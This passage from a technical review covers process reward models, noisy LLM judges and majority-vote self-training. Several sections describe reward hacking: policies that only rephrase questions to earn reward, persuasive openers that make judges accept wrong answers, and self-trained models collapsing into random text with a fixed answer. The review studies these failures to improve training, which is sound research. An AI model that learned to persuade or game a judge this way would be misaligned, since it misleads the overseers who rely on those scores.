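The reversal spans one percentage point, much less than the gap on ProcessBench, and a majority vote among the eight solutions reached 66.2%, more than any of the three graders. A developer who looked only at best-of-8 would still have picked the labels that were worst at finding errors.

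Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a *consensus filter*, which keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agree on where the first error is. The filter kept about 40% of the data. A grader trained on this data did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and far better than one trained on all the rollout labels. On a larger dataset, the filter helped produce a 7-billion-parameter grader with an F1 of 73.5. The judge scores 61.2 when asked directly, so the grader did more than copy the judge.

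Hard and soft labels performed about equally on unfiltered data, but hard labels did much better after filtering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that soft labels make it harder for the grader to learn to tell correct steps from incorrect ones, because many fully correct steps receive a label well below 1. They also tried requiring more rollouts to succeed before labeling a step correct, and results got worse with each increase. So if rollouts must be used to judge whether a step is valid, one success should be enough to label it correct.

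### Measuring progress with a separate prover

Zhang and colleagues treat the difference between success and validity as noise in the labels. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view in *Rewarding Progress*, arguing that step rewards exist to produce right final answers and that a policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find them. They object that prefix value credits a step with the merits of everything before it.

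Suppose a search can keep only one of two partial solutions. The first had an 80% chance of success, and its latest step reduced this to 75%. The second had a 40% chance, and its latest step raised it to 60%. Ranking by prefix value keeps the first, even though its latest step made success less likely. Progress, the change in the chance of success, is −5 percentage points for the first and +20 for the second.

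Formally, the progress that step *a* makes from prefix *h* is

*A*(*h*, *a*) = *Q*(*h*, *a*) − *V*(*h*)

where *V* is the chance of success before the step and *Q* the chance after it. Setlur and colleagues measure both under a separate model, the *prover*, which writes the completions. They then add the prover's progress, multiplied by a weight, to the value of the step for the policy itself. The combined score still favours promising solutions, but it also gives the search a reason to explore others that are improving.

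Using the policy as its own prover would add nothing in reinforcement learning, because standard algorithms already compute the same quantity when they compare how a step turned out with how the policy was expected to do.

A useful prover must also be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose the policy succeeds 30% of the time after a good step and 10% of the time after a poor one. One way to build a stronger prover is to let the policy try *K* times and count a success if any attempt is right. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − *Q*)ᴷ, where *Q* is the policy's success rate after the step. Both steps start from the same prefix, so the difference between their success rates equals the difference in their progress.

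| Prover | Success after the good step | Success after the poor step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model a hundred times less successful | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2 points |
| The policy itself | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| The policy with 4 attempts | 76% | 34% | 42 points |
| The policy with 32 attempts | almost 100% | 97% | 3 points |

The weak prover fails after either step and the strongest succeeds after either, so with each prover the two steps have nearly the same success rate. In Setlur and colleagues' search experiments with a small model, a prover given four attempts worked better than one given two or 32.

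When steps were rewarded by their value under a strong prover instead of by progress, the trained policies only rephrased the question. A strong prover can still solve the restated problem, so restating it earned a high reward.

The accompanying theory guarantees more improvement when the prover distinguishes more sharply between the policy's candidate steps, and less when the prover and the policy rank those steps in opposite ways. This does not require the prover to be the better problem solver. For a policy with 27 billion parameters, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than using the 27-billion-parameter model itself as the prover.

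Setlur and colleagues tested the method on the MATH problems with Google's Gemma models. Search guided by progress was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model. The abstract gives its compute efficiency as 1.5 to 5 times higher, but the results section gives 5 to 10 times. In reinforcement learning, progress rewards needed five to six times fewer samples than outcome rewards and ended more than 6% ahead in accuracy. These gains were large for 2024, since earlier step rewards from automatic labels had added only 1 to 2%.

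### Repairing the labels

Researchers have tried to make rollout labels track validity by removing the influence of the completing model. Sun and colleagues divide the prefix value after a step by the model's chance of success from the question alone, and call the step correct if the ratio exceeds 0.5. This avoids penalising every step of a hard problem, but a valid step can still be labelled an error if it makes success less likely. The careful addition of odd numbers lowered the chance of success from 90% to 38%, a ratio of 0.42, so it would count as an error.

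Ding and colleagues use the same ratio, capped at 1, as a soft label for the steps just before the apparent first error, because rollouts tend to place the error slightly late. They also run rollouts only where the labels are likely to be reliable. On questions the completing model often solves, they treat every step of a solution with a right answer as correct and test only the solutions with wrong answers.

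With 197,000 samples, this produced a grader with an F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 of the grader trained on PRM800K's human labels. (The paper's abstract reports a rise from 19.9, but that was the score of the untrained model when asked to judge solutions.) The new grader still raised false alarms on hard problems, accepting only 53.1% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 86.3% for the grader trained on human labels.

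To remove the cause of one type of labeling error, Xie and colleagues had a language model read each successful completion and discard it as evidence for a step if it succeeded by reversing that step. This raised their grader's F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. The filter can't correct the labels of valid steps whose completions failed, because a failed completion doesn't show which step was wrong. To fix those labels, they repeatedly retrained the grader and replaced any label that differed sharply from its prediction, which raised F1 to 57.4.

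Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, make no attempt to recover validity. They accept prefix value as the target and try to estimate it better. If a model's true chance of success is 50%, sixteen completions will often produce six or ten successes instead of eight, yet ordinary training treats the observed fraction as exact. Their grader instead predicts a whole distribution over the prefix value *q*:

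*q* ~ Beta(*μκ*, (1 − *μ*)*κ*), with *M* ~ Binomial(*K*, *q*)

The mean *μ* is the usual score, and the concentration *κ* indicates how much to trust it. Training rewards the grader for assigning high probability to the observed count *M*, so a confident prediction that misses the count receives a larger penalty than an uncertain one. A selection rule can then lower the scores of solutions that contain many uncertain steps.

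On mathematics problems with images, this better estimate of prefix value improved best-of-16 selection by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the underlying model. Detection of faulty steps hardly changed. It improved slightly for two models, worsened slightly for one and stayed the same for the fourth. One would expect this difference if prefix value and step correctness are different quantities.

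*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses one model with two outputs. One estimates whether the steps so far are correct, using labels from a judge, and the other estimates the chance of eventual success. The score is a weighted sum of the two. The idea comes from A*, a path-finding algorithm that adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining.

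In a preliminary test, a grader trained on correctness was better at detecting errors early in a solution, and one trained on prefix value was better at detecting later ones. A likely reason is that an early mistake leaves more room for repair, so it reduces the chance of success less than a late one does. The combined model did better than either throughout. With the larger of two Qwen models, it also selected the right answer 68.3% of the time, averaged over three problem sets and several sample sizes, compared with 66.3% for the grader trained on correctness alone.

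### Right guesses from inconclusive reasoning

Step rewards are still not the usual way to train reasoning models, two years after Setlur and colleagues' experiments. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2026) describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as the mainstream method. GRPO samples several solutions to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, without judging individual steps. Methods such as VinePPO sample completions at every step during training, but Qian and colleagues think this takes too much computation for the long traces that models now write.

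Qian and colleagues propose testing each trace at a single point. In a preliminary study, they cut off the last tenth of the reasoning in traces from two models with 30 billion parameters and had the models finish the traces again. For short correct traces on hard problems, only 74% of the new endings were right on average, even though nine tenths of the original reasoning was kept. They conclude that the models had often guessed the answer before their reasoning established it. Many traces that had ended in wrong answers led to right ones when the models finished them again.

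Their method replaces the reward for the original answer with the average result of eight new endings, which roughly doubles the compute needed for sampling. This lowers the reward for lucky guesses and raises it for sound reasoning with an unlucky ending. On the 2026 AIME, one of the two models scored 95.4% after this training and 91.5% after ordinary GRPO, and the other scored 90.0% and 89.0%. These gains may be overstated, because Qian and colleagues used scores on the same competitions to choose which version of each model to report. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the larger gain is little more than one problem. On programming tasks, the method clearly beat GRPO in three of four comparisons and did slightly worse in the other.

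The new endings measure different things depending on where the reasoning is cut. When Qian and colleagues kept a quarter of the reasoning or less, training made the model worse because the reward mostly reflected how hard the question was. When they kept 99%, most of the benefit disappeared because the text often already contained the answer. In between, the reward measures whether the reasoning has made the model nearly certain of the answer. Invalid reasoning can also do this. After the false claim about averages, for example, nearly every new ending would give 10,000.

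### The role of the answer checker

All these methods start by counting right answers, and the later corrections adjust that count. Zhang and colleagues collected half a million questions with known answers. Setlur and colleagues matched the text of final answers against an answer key. Qian and colleagues call their checker for mathematics nearly perfect. The adjustments for a model's strength also require the key, because they depend on how often the model solves the question.

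The answer must also be hard to guess. On a yes-or-no question, a model that picks at random is right half the time, so with eight completions per step, 99.6% of steps would receive a hard label of 1 regardless of their content.

Qian and colleagues believe their method could also work in training on human feedback, but leave this to future work. For the ward question, nobody could count the right answers.

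## What goes wrong when a fallible judge grades the rollouts?

Without an answer key, a developer can sample rollouts from every step and have a judge decide which ones reached a right answer. The share the judge accepts depends on the judge's mistakes as well as on the prefix value. If the judge errs equally often whatever the policy writes, the labels become noisier but still tend to rank steps correctly. If some steps make the judge more likely to accept wrong answers, those steps get high labels without making a right answer more likely.

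### Errors at a constant rate

Suppose the judge accepts a wrong answer with probability *a* and rejects a right one with probability *b*. From a prefix of value *v*, a fraction *v* of the rollouts end in a right answer, and the judge accepts 1 − *b* of these. The remaining 1 − *v* end in a wrong answer, and the judge accepts *a* of those. The expected share of accepted rollouts, the prefix's score, is

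*s* = (1 − *b*)*v* + *a*(1 − *v*) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*v*

As long as *a* + *b* is below 1, a better prefix has a higher expected score, but the differences between prefixes shrink. With *a* = *b* = 0.2, a step that raises the prefix value from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the expected score only from 0.44 to 0.56. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 95 rollouts from each prefix with a perfect answer checker and about 270 with this judge.

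Hard labels suffer more, because a single false acceptance is enough to mark a hopeless step, from which the policy can never reach a right answer, as correct. The earlier formula for hard labels gives the probability of this, with *a* in place of the prefix value:

1 − (1 − *a*)ᴷ

Suppose a step is marked correct when the judge accepts at least one of its rollouts. With eight rollouts, a judge that accepts one wrong answer in twenty has a 34% chance of marking a step correct even if it never leads to a right answer. For a judge that accepts one in ten, the chance is 57%. Sampling more rollouts raises these chances, and with 32, even the better judge would mark such a step correct 81% of the time.

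When an answer key was available, the Alibaba researchers got the best results by counting a step as correct if at least one rollout from it succeeded. With a fallible judge, it is safer to require a majority. If the judge accepts one wrong answer in ten, a step that never leads to a right answer has less than a 0.1% chance of getting at least five of eight rollouts accepted. But a majority rule also rejects many sound steps on hard questions. If the policy succeeds 30% of the time from a valid step, and the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the step fails to get a majority about nine times in ten.

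### Steps that change the error rate

The rate *a* can differ between prefixes even if the judge treats every answer consistently, because the policy makes different mistakes after different prefixes. Suppose a staffing change caused the rise in infections on the ward, and the judge accepts either staffing or better detection as an explanation but rejects anything far-fetched. After the analyst's first step, two rollouts in ten give staffing as the cause, one gives better detection and seven give the weather, so the judge accepts three. After step 4, in which she notices the change in swab testing, two still give staffing, but seven now give better detection and only one gives the weather, so the judge accepts nine. The score has tripled because the judge now accepts seven of the eight wrong answers instead of one, but the prefix value is still 0.2.

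A step can also influence the judge directly. Every rollout from a prefix contains that prefix, so a judge that reads whole traces will see any persuasive sentence in it every time. Even a simple sentence can work. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which language-model judges accepted 35 to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with "Let's solve this problem step by step". Showing the judge only the final answers would prevent this influence, but it would not help with the ward example, where the wrong answers themselves became more plausible.

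The following table compares an honest step with two persuasive ones. The judge rejects one right answer in ten throughout.

| | Prefix value *v* | Wrong answers accepted, *a* | Score *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| After a real advance | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| After a merely persuasive step | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| After a persuasive step that also misleads the policy | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

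The real advance doubles the chance of a right answer, but it scores lower than a step that only makes wrong answers more convincing, and even lower than a step that halves the chance of a right answer. Measuring progress instead of value doesn't help, because the merely persuasive step raises the score by 0.24 and the real advance raises it by only 0.16.

More rollouts make the wrong ranking more likely. With eight rollouts from each prefix, the merely persuasive step would outscore the real advance about half the time, score lower a little over a quarter of the time, and tie otherwise. With a thousand from each, it would almost always score higher.

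Raising *a* by some amount raises the score by (1 − *v*) times that amount, so persuasion raises the score most on hard questions, where nearly all the policy's answers are wrong. Training on these scores would strongly reward the policy for learning persuasion on the questions it can't solve.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows *a* and *b*, and they are the same for every prefix, rearranging the formula recovers the prefix value:

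*v* = (*s* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

For the judge with *a* = *b* = 0.2, a score of 0.44 is corrected to (0.44 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.4. The division magnifies random error, so this method needs more rollouts than an answer checker for the same precision. If the error rates vary, correcting with their usual values leaves the bias in place. In the table above, correcting with *a* = *b* = 0.1 changes the real advance's score from 0.42 to the correct 0.4, but leaves the merely persuasive step at 0.5 when it should be 0.2.

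Cai and colleagues tested such corrections in reinforcement learning, where the judge's verdict on a final answer serves as the reward. Their *backward correction* replaces each reward using the formula above. Their *forward correction* needs only *b*, and weights accepted answers by *b* and rejected answers by *b* − 1 (0.2 and −0.8 if *b* = 0.2). The weights then average zero for right answers and −(1 − *a* − *b*) for wrong ones, so training pushes the policy away from wrong answers.

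Ordinary GRPO would cancel both corrections, because it subtracts the average reward of a group of answers and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards that differ only by a constant shift and scale come out the same. Cai and colleagues therefore omit this normalization, so their comparisons with ordinary GRPO change both the correction and the normalization.

In their first experiments, they used mathematics problems with reference answers and flipped the correct rewards at random, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2. Either correction brought accuracy close to that of training on clean rewards. They then made the rate of wrongful rejection depend on the answer's format, from 5% for some formats to 45% for others, and set false acceptance at 20%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 20.3% on six benchmarks before training and 17.6% after training on the uncorrected rewards. It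 reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

Training on uncorrected rewards was therefore worse than no training. False acceptances on hard questions probably contributed. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, a judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers will accept at least one of them 83% of the time, and GRPO will reinforce it as the best of the group. The corrections worked well in the experiment, but this result doesn't extend to persuasive but wrong steps, because only the rate of wrongful rejection varied with the answer's content. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a bias remains when superficial features of the text affect the judge's errors, and recommend also making the judge harder to fool.

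They also trained four models with real graders. One grader was a program that compared final answers with the reference answer, and another was a small language model used as a judge. In a third arrangement, called *appeals*, the judge re-examined some of the answers the program had rejected. The table gives average accuracy on the same six benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
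|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Answer matching | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Judge | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Matching with appeals | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| Matching with appeals and forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

Every model did worse when trained on the judge's verdicts than on the matching program's, and the Llama model ended up worse than it was before training. Appeals alone reduced accuracy for three of the four models. An appeal can only turn a rejection into an acceptance, so each wrong answer approved on appeal adds a false acceptance.

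### Estimating the error rates

Cai and colleagues estimated *b* during training from the share of the program's rejected answers that the judge accepted when it rechecked them. This works only if the judge's rechecks are correct and the program seldom accepts a wrong answer. Both assumptions are reasonable when a reference answer exists, but without one the rates have to be found another way.

We can't estimate the judge's error rates from its verdicts alone. Suppose a judge accepts half of all the answers to questions like the one about the ward. This could happen if half the answers were right and the judge never erred. It could also happen if 20% were right and the judge accepted 40% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones, or if 80% were right and it accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 40% of right ones. Collecting more verdicts would measure the acceptance rate more precisely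 but wouldn't distinguish between these cases.

Using several judges helps only if they make their mistakes independently, which is a strong assumption. If three judges did so, and each did better than chance, the pattern of their agreements would determine their error rates. But three judges provide just enough information to calculate those rates, and none to check whether the mistakes are independent. Three models that all find better detection plausible would agree for that reason alone.

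Where some trusted labels exist, they can help correct for the judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many from a judge to estimate how often a model's outputs fail. The method uses the human labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's two error rates. It then fits a statistical model to all the labels to estimate the failure rate and both error rates together, keeping the error rates within those ranges. On data about toxic comments and unsafe responses, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with methods that lack such limits. Estimating separate error rates for outputs grouped by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

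Shen and colleagues also prove that if someone fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values, more data eliminates the random error in the estimate but not the bias. The same algebra shows that when a prefix's value is 0.2, a small mistake in the assumed *a* distorts the corrected value four times as much as an equal mistake in *b*, because wrong answers outnumber right ones four to one.

Even with human labels, this method estimates averages over many outputs. Correcting the score of one step in the ward analysis would require the judge's error rate on answers that continue from that step. A human labeller would also have to know the cause of the infections.

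### Does a more accurate judge produce a better policy?

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well a judge's accuracy predicts the benefit of training with it. They trained two small models to answer medical and scientific questions, using either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the more capable GPT-OSS-20B to judge answers against a rubric for each question. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the trained models. They then varied how the judge gave its verdicts.

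In one study, the judge either said whether an answer met each criterion or rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings led to better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of the 8 with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. But that judge's ratings were less accurate than its yes-or-no verdicts in all four settings where the researchers measured accuracy. Ratings probably led to better policies because they produced fewer ties. GRPO learns little from a judge that often gives every answer in a group the same score, even if the score is right.

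Other changes to the judge affected its accuracy and the resulting policies in the same direction. When the judge assessed all criteria at once instead of one at a time, its accuracy fell in 7 of 8 settings and the policies were better in only 6 of 16 comparisons. When it wrote its critique after the verdict instead of before, its accuracy was highest in 5 of 8 settings and the policies were best in 12 of 16 comparisons.

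These results are weak evidence about truth. The researchers measured a judge's accuracy by its agreement with a vote of three stronger models, not with human experts, and one of the three was GPT-OSS-120B, which also scored the final policies. Many of the differences between policies were also small, such as when ratings raised one policy's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, from 0.158 to 0.164. Still, the results suggest that overall accuracy is an incomplete guide, because it doesn't show whether a judge can tell two similar answers apart or whether its mistakes favour a particular kind of step.

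Developers can catch some false acceptances without knowing the right answer. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on up to 233 tasks that required agents to use tools and often to produce files. In early tests, the judge had given credit for empty outputs, for runs in which the agent did nothing substantial, and for runs that lacked required files. The researchers therefore wrote rules to flag suspicious scores and sent those cases to a second judge from a different model family. The second judge saw the complete record of what the agent did, whereas the first had seen only a summary. It found 143 positive scores unsupported, and the researchers set them to zero.

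Dividing 143 by the benchmark's 9,218 runs does not give the judge's error rate, because the audit left out scores that a program assigned without a judge, and the second judge looked only at flagged cases among the rest. The rules also catch only failures that leave a visible sign, such as a missing file. Rules of this kind would not flag a complete, well-written report that blamed better detection for the infections.

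### Rollouts or a direct judgment of the prefix

If the judge is fallible anyway, a developer could skip the rollouts and ask it to grade each prefix directly. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses rollouts for some tasks and direct grading for others.

| Type of task | Example | How a step gets its label |
|---|---|---|
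| Clear steps, cheap rollouts | Making a mathematical explanation engaging | A judge reads the complete rollouts, and the step is positive if it approves more than half |
| Clear steps, costly rollouts | A conversation that needs real users | The judge grades the conversation so far |
| No clear steps | General question answering | A reward model trained on preferences between complete responses scores the partial response |

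For the first type, they calibrate the judge on a few human ratings. This makes sense for engagement, where the goal is an explanation that people rate highly. For the ward question, ratings would measure which explanations people find convincing, so a judge calibrated on them could be wrong whenever people are.

Shen and colleagues consider rollouts more robust than a direct grade and recommend direct grading only to save computation. With rollouts, the judge reads finished answers instead of having to predict where a prefix will lead, and averaging reduces the effect of mistakes that differ between rollouts. But if the prefix misleads the judge, all the rollouts share the mistake and averaging doesn't remove it. A direct grade has the same weakness and lacks the benefit of averaging. The third method also applies a model trained on complete responses to incomplete ones, a mismatch that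 the same paper criticises in earlier work.

Tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that prefixes (partial answers) are harder to grade than complete answers. When a judge chose the best of several complete answers, its choice beat a single answer in all 32 settings. The average gain grew from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 points with 40, so the judge made good use of more candidates despite its mistakes. In another test, the judge scored prefixes for their potential and the policy continued only the highest-scoring ones. This often helped, and with the larger of two judges it raised a small Qwen model's score on medical questions from 26.4 to as much as 52.3. But it lowered a Llama model's score on science questions with both judges and at every search size, from 55.1 to between 40.5 and 54.8. In both tests the judge could consult a rubric describing a good answer, which nobody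 could write for the ward without knowing the cause.

### Rewarding the words that influenced the judge

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) needs neither rollouts nor a separate grade for each step. It has a judge decide whether a complete answer meets each criterion in a rubric, then calculates which tokens contributed most to each favourable verdict.

1. The judge reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and outputs "True" or "False".
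2. If the verdict is "True", the method calculates how sensitive its log-probability is to each token of the answer. This sensitivity is a gradient *g*ₜ with respect to the token's embedding *e*ₜ, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.
3. The product *g*ₜ · *e*ₜ estimates how much the token contributed to the verdict, compared with an embedding of zeros.
4. A softmax function converts these estimates into positive shares that add up to 1.
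5. Each token receives its share of the reward *R* for meeting the criterion:

*r*ₜ = *R* × softmax(*g*ₜ · *e*ₜ / *τ*)

The setting *τ* controls how strongly the reward concentrates on the most influential tokens. Training credits each token with its own reward and the rewards of all later tokens. The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, so the method requires no stronger model.

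Tests of the method used medical and scientific questions, with other language models scoring the results against rubrics. On HealthBench, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 32.2 before training, 39.5 after ordinary GRPO and 44.5 with the new method. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the scores were 45.5, 47.8 and 51.1. On two medical datasets, the method also matched ordinary GRPO with a little over half as many training steps. Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter judge with one of 30 billion raised the HealthBench score only from 44.5 to 45.9.

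A comparison with two simpler versions, which used only the size of the gradient and ignored its direction, also supports the way the method distributes credit. *Grad2Reward* reports that both did better than ordinary GRPO, but the GRPO scores in its comparison table are those of the untrained model. Compared with the GRPO scores elsewhere in the paper, the simpler versions did worse on HealthBench and on one of the two science datasets. To improve training, the division of reward among tokens therefore has to reflect what moved the judge towards its verdict.

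A token's influence on the judge may have nothing to do with whether the step is valid or useful. When the judge correctly accepts an answer, the most influential tokens may well be the ones that make it good, but when it wrongly accepts one, *Grad2Reward* gives the most credit to whatever caused the mistake. Ordinary GRPO would spread the undeserved reward evenly over the whole answer, whereas *Grad2Reward* would concentrate it on the sentence that persuaded the judge and the text leading up to it. The softmax also gives every token a positive share, so even an error that made the judge less confident receives a small part of the reward when the verdict is favourable.

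## Can agreement among a model's own answers replace the answer key?

When a policy answers the same mathematics question many times, its right answers all match but its wrong ones often differ, so the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. Several training methods use this answer, called a *pseudo-answer*, in place of one from an answer key. They only need a way to tell whether two answers match, not a judge. These methods have produced large gains in mathematics, but agreement measures how often the policy gives an answer, and a bad step can make it give a wrong answer more often.

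### From votes to labels

*Test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL) trains a model on the same questions it has to answer. The model writes many solutions to each question, typically 64, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-answer. Solutions that end in it earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. Training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. The model then writes new solutions, and their most common answer becomes the new pseudo-answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) presents *self-rewarded training*, which uses the same reward on ordinary training questions.

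Both methods reward whole solutions. To label steps in the same way, a developer could take one vote on the question, sample rollouts from each prefix *h*, and calculate

*s*(*h*) = share of rollouts from *h* that end in the pseudo-answer

If the pseudo-answer is right, this score estimates the prefix value, as it would with an answer key. Otherwise, it estimates the chance of reaching that particular wrong answer.

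### When is the majority right?

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 11 voters choose between two answers, each voter is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 75% of the time. With 101 voters, it is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time with 11 voters and about 2% with 101.

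A policy's samples share its misconceptions, so they tend to go wrong on the same questions even though each is drawn separately. Suppose a policy answers yes-or-no questions, and its samples are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, which averages to 60%. A majority vote among 11 samples is almost always right on the first half but right only 8% of the time on the second. Overall, the vote is right 54% of the time, which is worse than a single sample.

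Voting works better when there are many possible answers. The right answer can win with 30% of the samples if no single wrong answer gets as many, which is common when the answer is a number.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why a vote can be wrong. The policy may prefer a wrong answer, or a small sample may fail to reflect its preference. For questions with two possible answers, let *ρ* be the policy's chance of being right and *m* the number of samples. The chance that the vote differs from the policy's preferred answer is at most

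exp(−2*m*(*ρ* − ½)²)

Taking more samples quickly removes the second kind of error but makes the first kind permanent. With *ρ* = 0.4 and 256 samples, the vote gives the wrong answer at least 99.4% of the time.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers generally can't detect a model's preference for a wrong answer without outside information, because the vote may be just as decisive as one for the right answer. Their method therefore addresses only the sampling error, by training more cautiously on questions where the vote is divided. It matched or beat the best rival method in 24 of 30 comparisons on mathematical and knowledge-based questions.

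### A step that overturns the vote

An invented example shows what a wrong preference does to step labels. A weak policy is asked how many posts a straight 100-metre fence needs if there is one every 10 metres. The right answer is 11, because there is a post at each end. The policy answers 10 in 45% of samples and 11 in 30%, with the rest scattered, so the pseudo-answer is 10.

| | Rollouts ending in 11 (right) | Rollouts ending in 10 (wrong) | Score against the original vote | Score after a new vote |
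|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 30% | 45% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| After "there is a post at each end" | 70% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| After "the number of posts is 100 ÷ 10" | 5% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The remark about the ends more than doubles the chance of a right answer. But it looks like a serious error when scored against the original vote, because it exposes the policy's most common mistake.

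Holding a new vote at each prefix fixes this case. After the good step, 11 becomes the pseudo-answer and the score rises from 0.45 to 0.70. But the invalid step now raises the score even more, from 0.45 to 0.90. With re-voting, the score is the share of rollouts that give the most common answer, so it measures how consistent the policy's answers are. In the ward analysis, a bare assertion that staffing caused the rise in infections would lead nearly every rollout to the same answer and score close to 1, while a careful remark that raised a second possible cause would lower the score.

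### Collapse in self-training

Shafayat and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, separately on three collections of mathematics problems, then tested it on competition problems outside those collections. At best, training on votes among the model's own answers roughly doubled the untrained model's accuracy. For two of the collections, this worked about as well as training on the answer key.

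On DAPO, the third and more challenging collection, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. When the researchers read the model's solutions, they found essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal under the reward, because the model's answers then always agree.

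*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) measured a similar collapse in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to nearly every question, which is correct for only about 2.4% of them.

Training on votes may also do damage that doesn't show up in average accuracy. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through TTRL with three models and two mathematics benchmarks. The models reliably solved 44.5% of the problems from the start, learned to solve 0.7% and got worse at 21.6%. (The paper first describes the 21.6% as a share of the initially solvable problems, but then compares it directly with the 0.7%.) The damage varied widely between models. On MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter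 Llama model got worse at 53.8% of the problems, Qwen2.5-7B at 13.8%, and Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of them, at 0.8%.

There is some reason to doubt these percentages, because they don't fit the paper's overall accuracy figures. Lin and colleagues report that the Llama model's accuracy fell by an average of 63 percentage points on its degraded problems. If those made up 53.8% of all problems, overall accuracy should have fallen by about 34 points, and no other group of problems gained nearly enough to compensate. Yet the paper also reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two measurements may come from different samples or settings.

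The paper's account of how models get worse on some problems is more plausible, since it follows from the reward. Once a wrong answer wins the vote, training makes it more common, so it is more likely to win again. On the problems that the Llama model ended up getting wrong, the right answer received about 58% of the votes at first, but almost none by the last third of training.

### Why training on wrong votes can still help

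*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why training a model on its own majority answers works even when many of them are wrong. The main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on 256 questions at a time, and its majority answer was right on only about a third of them. Training on these answers still changed the model in nearly the same direction as training on the answer key would have.

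This happens because all questions share the model's parameters. Each question pulls the parameters in some direction, and the model moves by the sum of these pulls. In batches of 64 to 128, a question's own pull accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. If the pulls from 256 wrong labels point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum is only about 16 times a single pull (√256 = 16). Pulls from correct labels can add up to much more if they share a direction.

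Wilson and colleagues compared the directions of updates from votes and updates from the key by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. After correcting for the random choice of questions, they found a cosine of 1, within measurement error, for five models from two families. The main comparison left out questions on which the model's answers were all correct or all wrong, because the key gives no direction there. When the researchers included such questions for the 4-billion-parameter model, the cosine barely changed, but the part of the update from votes that pointed elsewhere grew from 43% to 75% of the size of the key's update.

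They then deliberately reversed some of the correct labels. Reversing 30% at random left the direction intact. Reversing 20% by moving the reward from the longest right answers to the shortest wrong ones reduced the cosine to 0.29, and reversing 31% this way would have moved the model away from the right answers. The similarity of the errors therefore matters more than their number. A judge that rewards the same persuasive phrase in every answer is harmful because its errors are similar.

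Training a model on its own majority answers can also correct wrong majorities. Among the hardest problems in MATH-500, which the model never trained on, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was correct for 13 of them, about three times as many as drawing new samples without training would produce.

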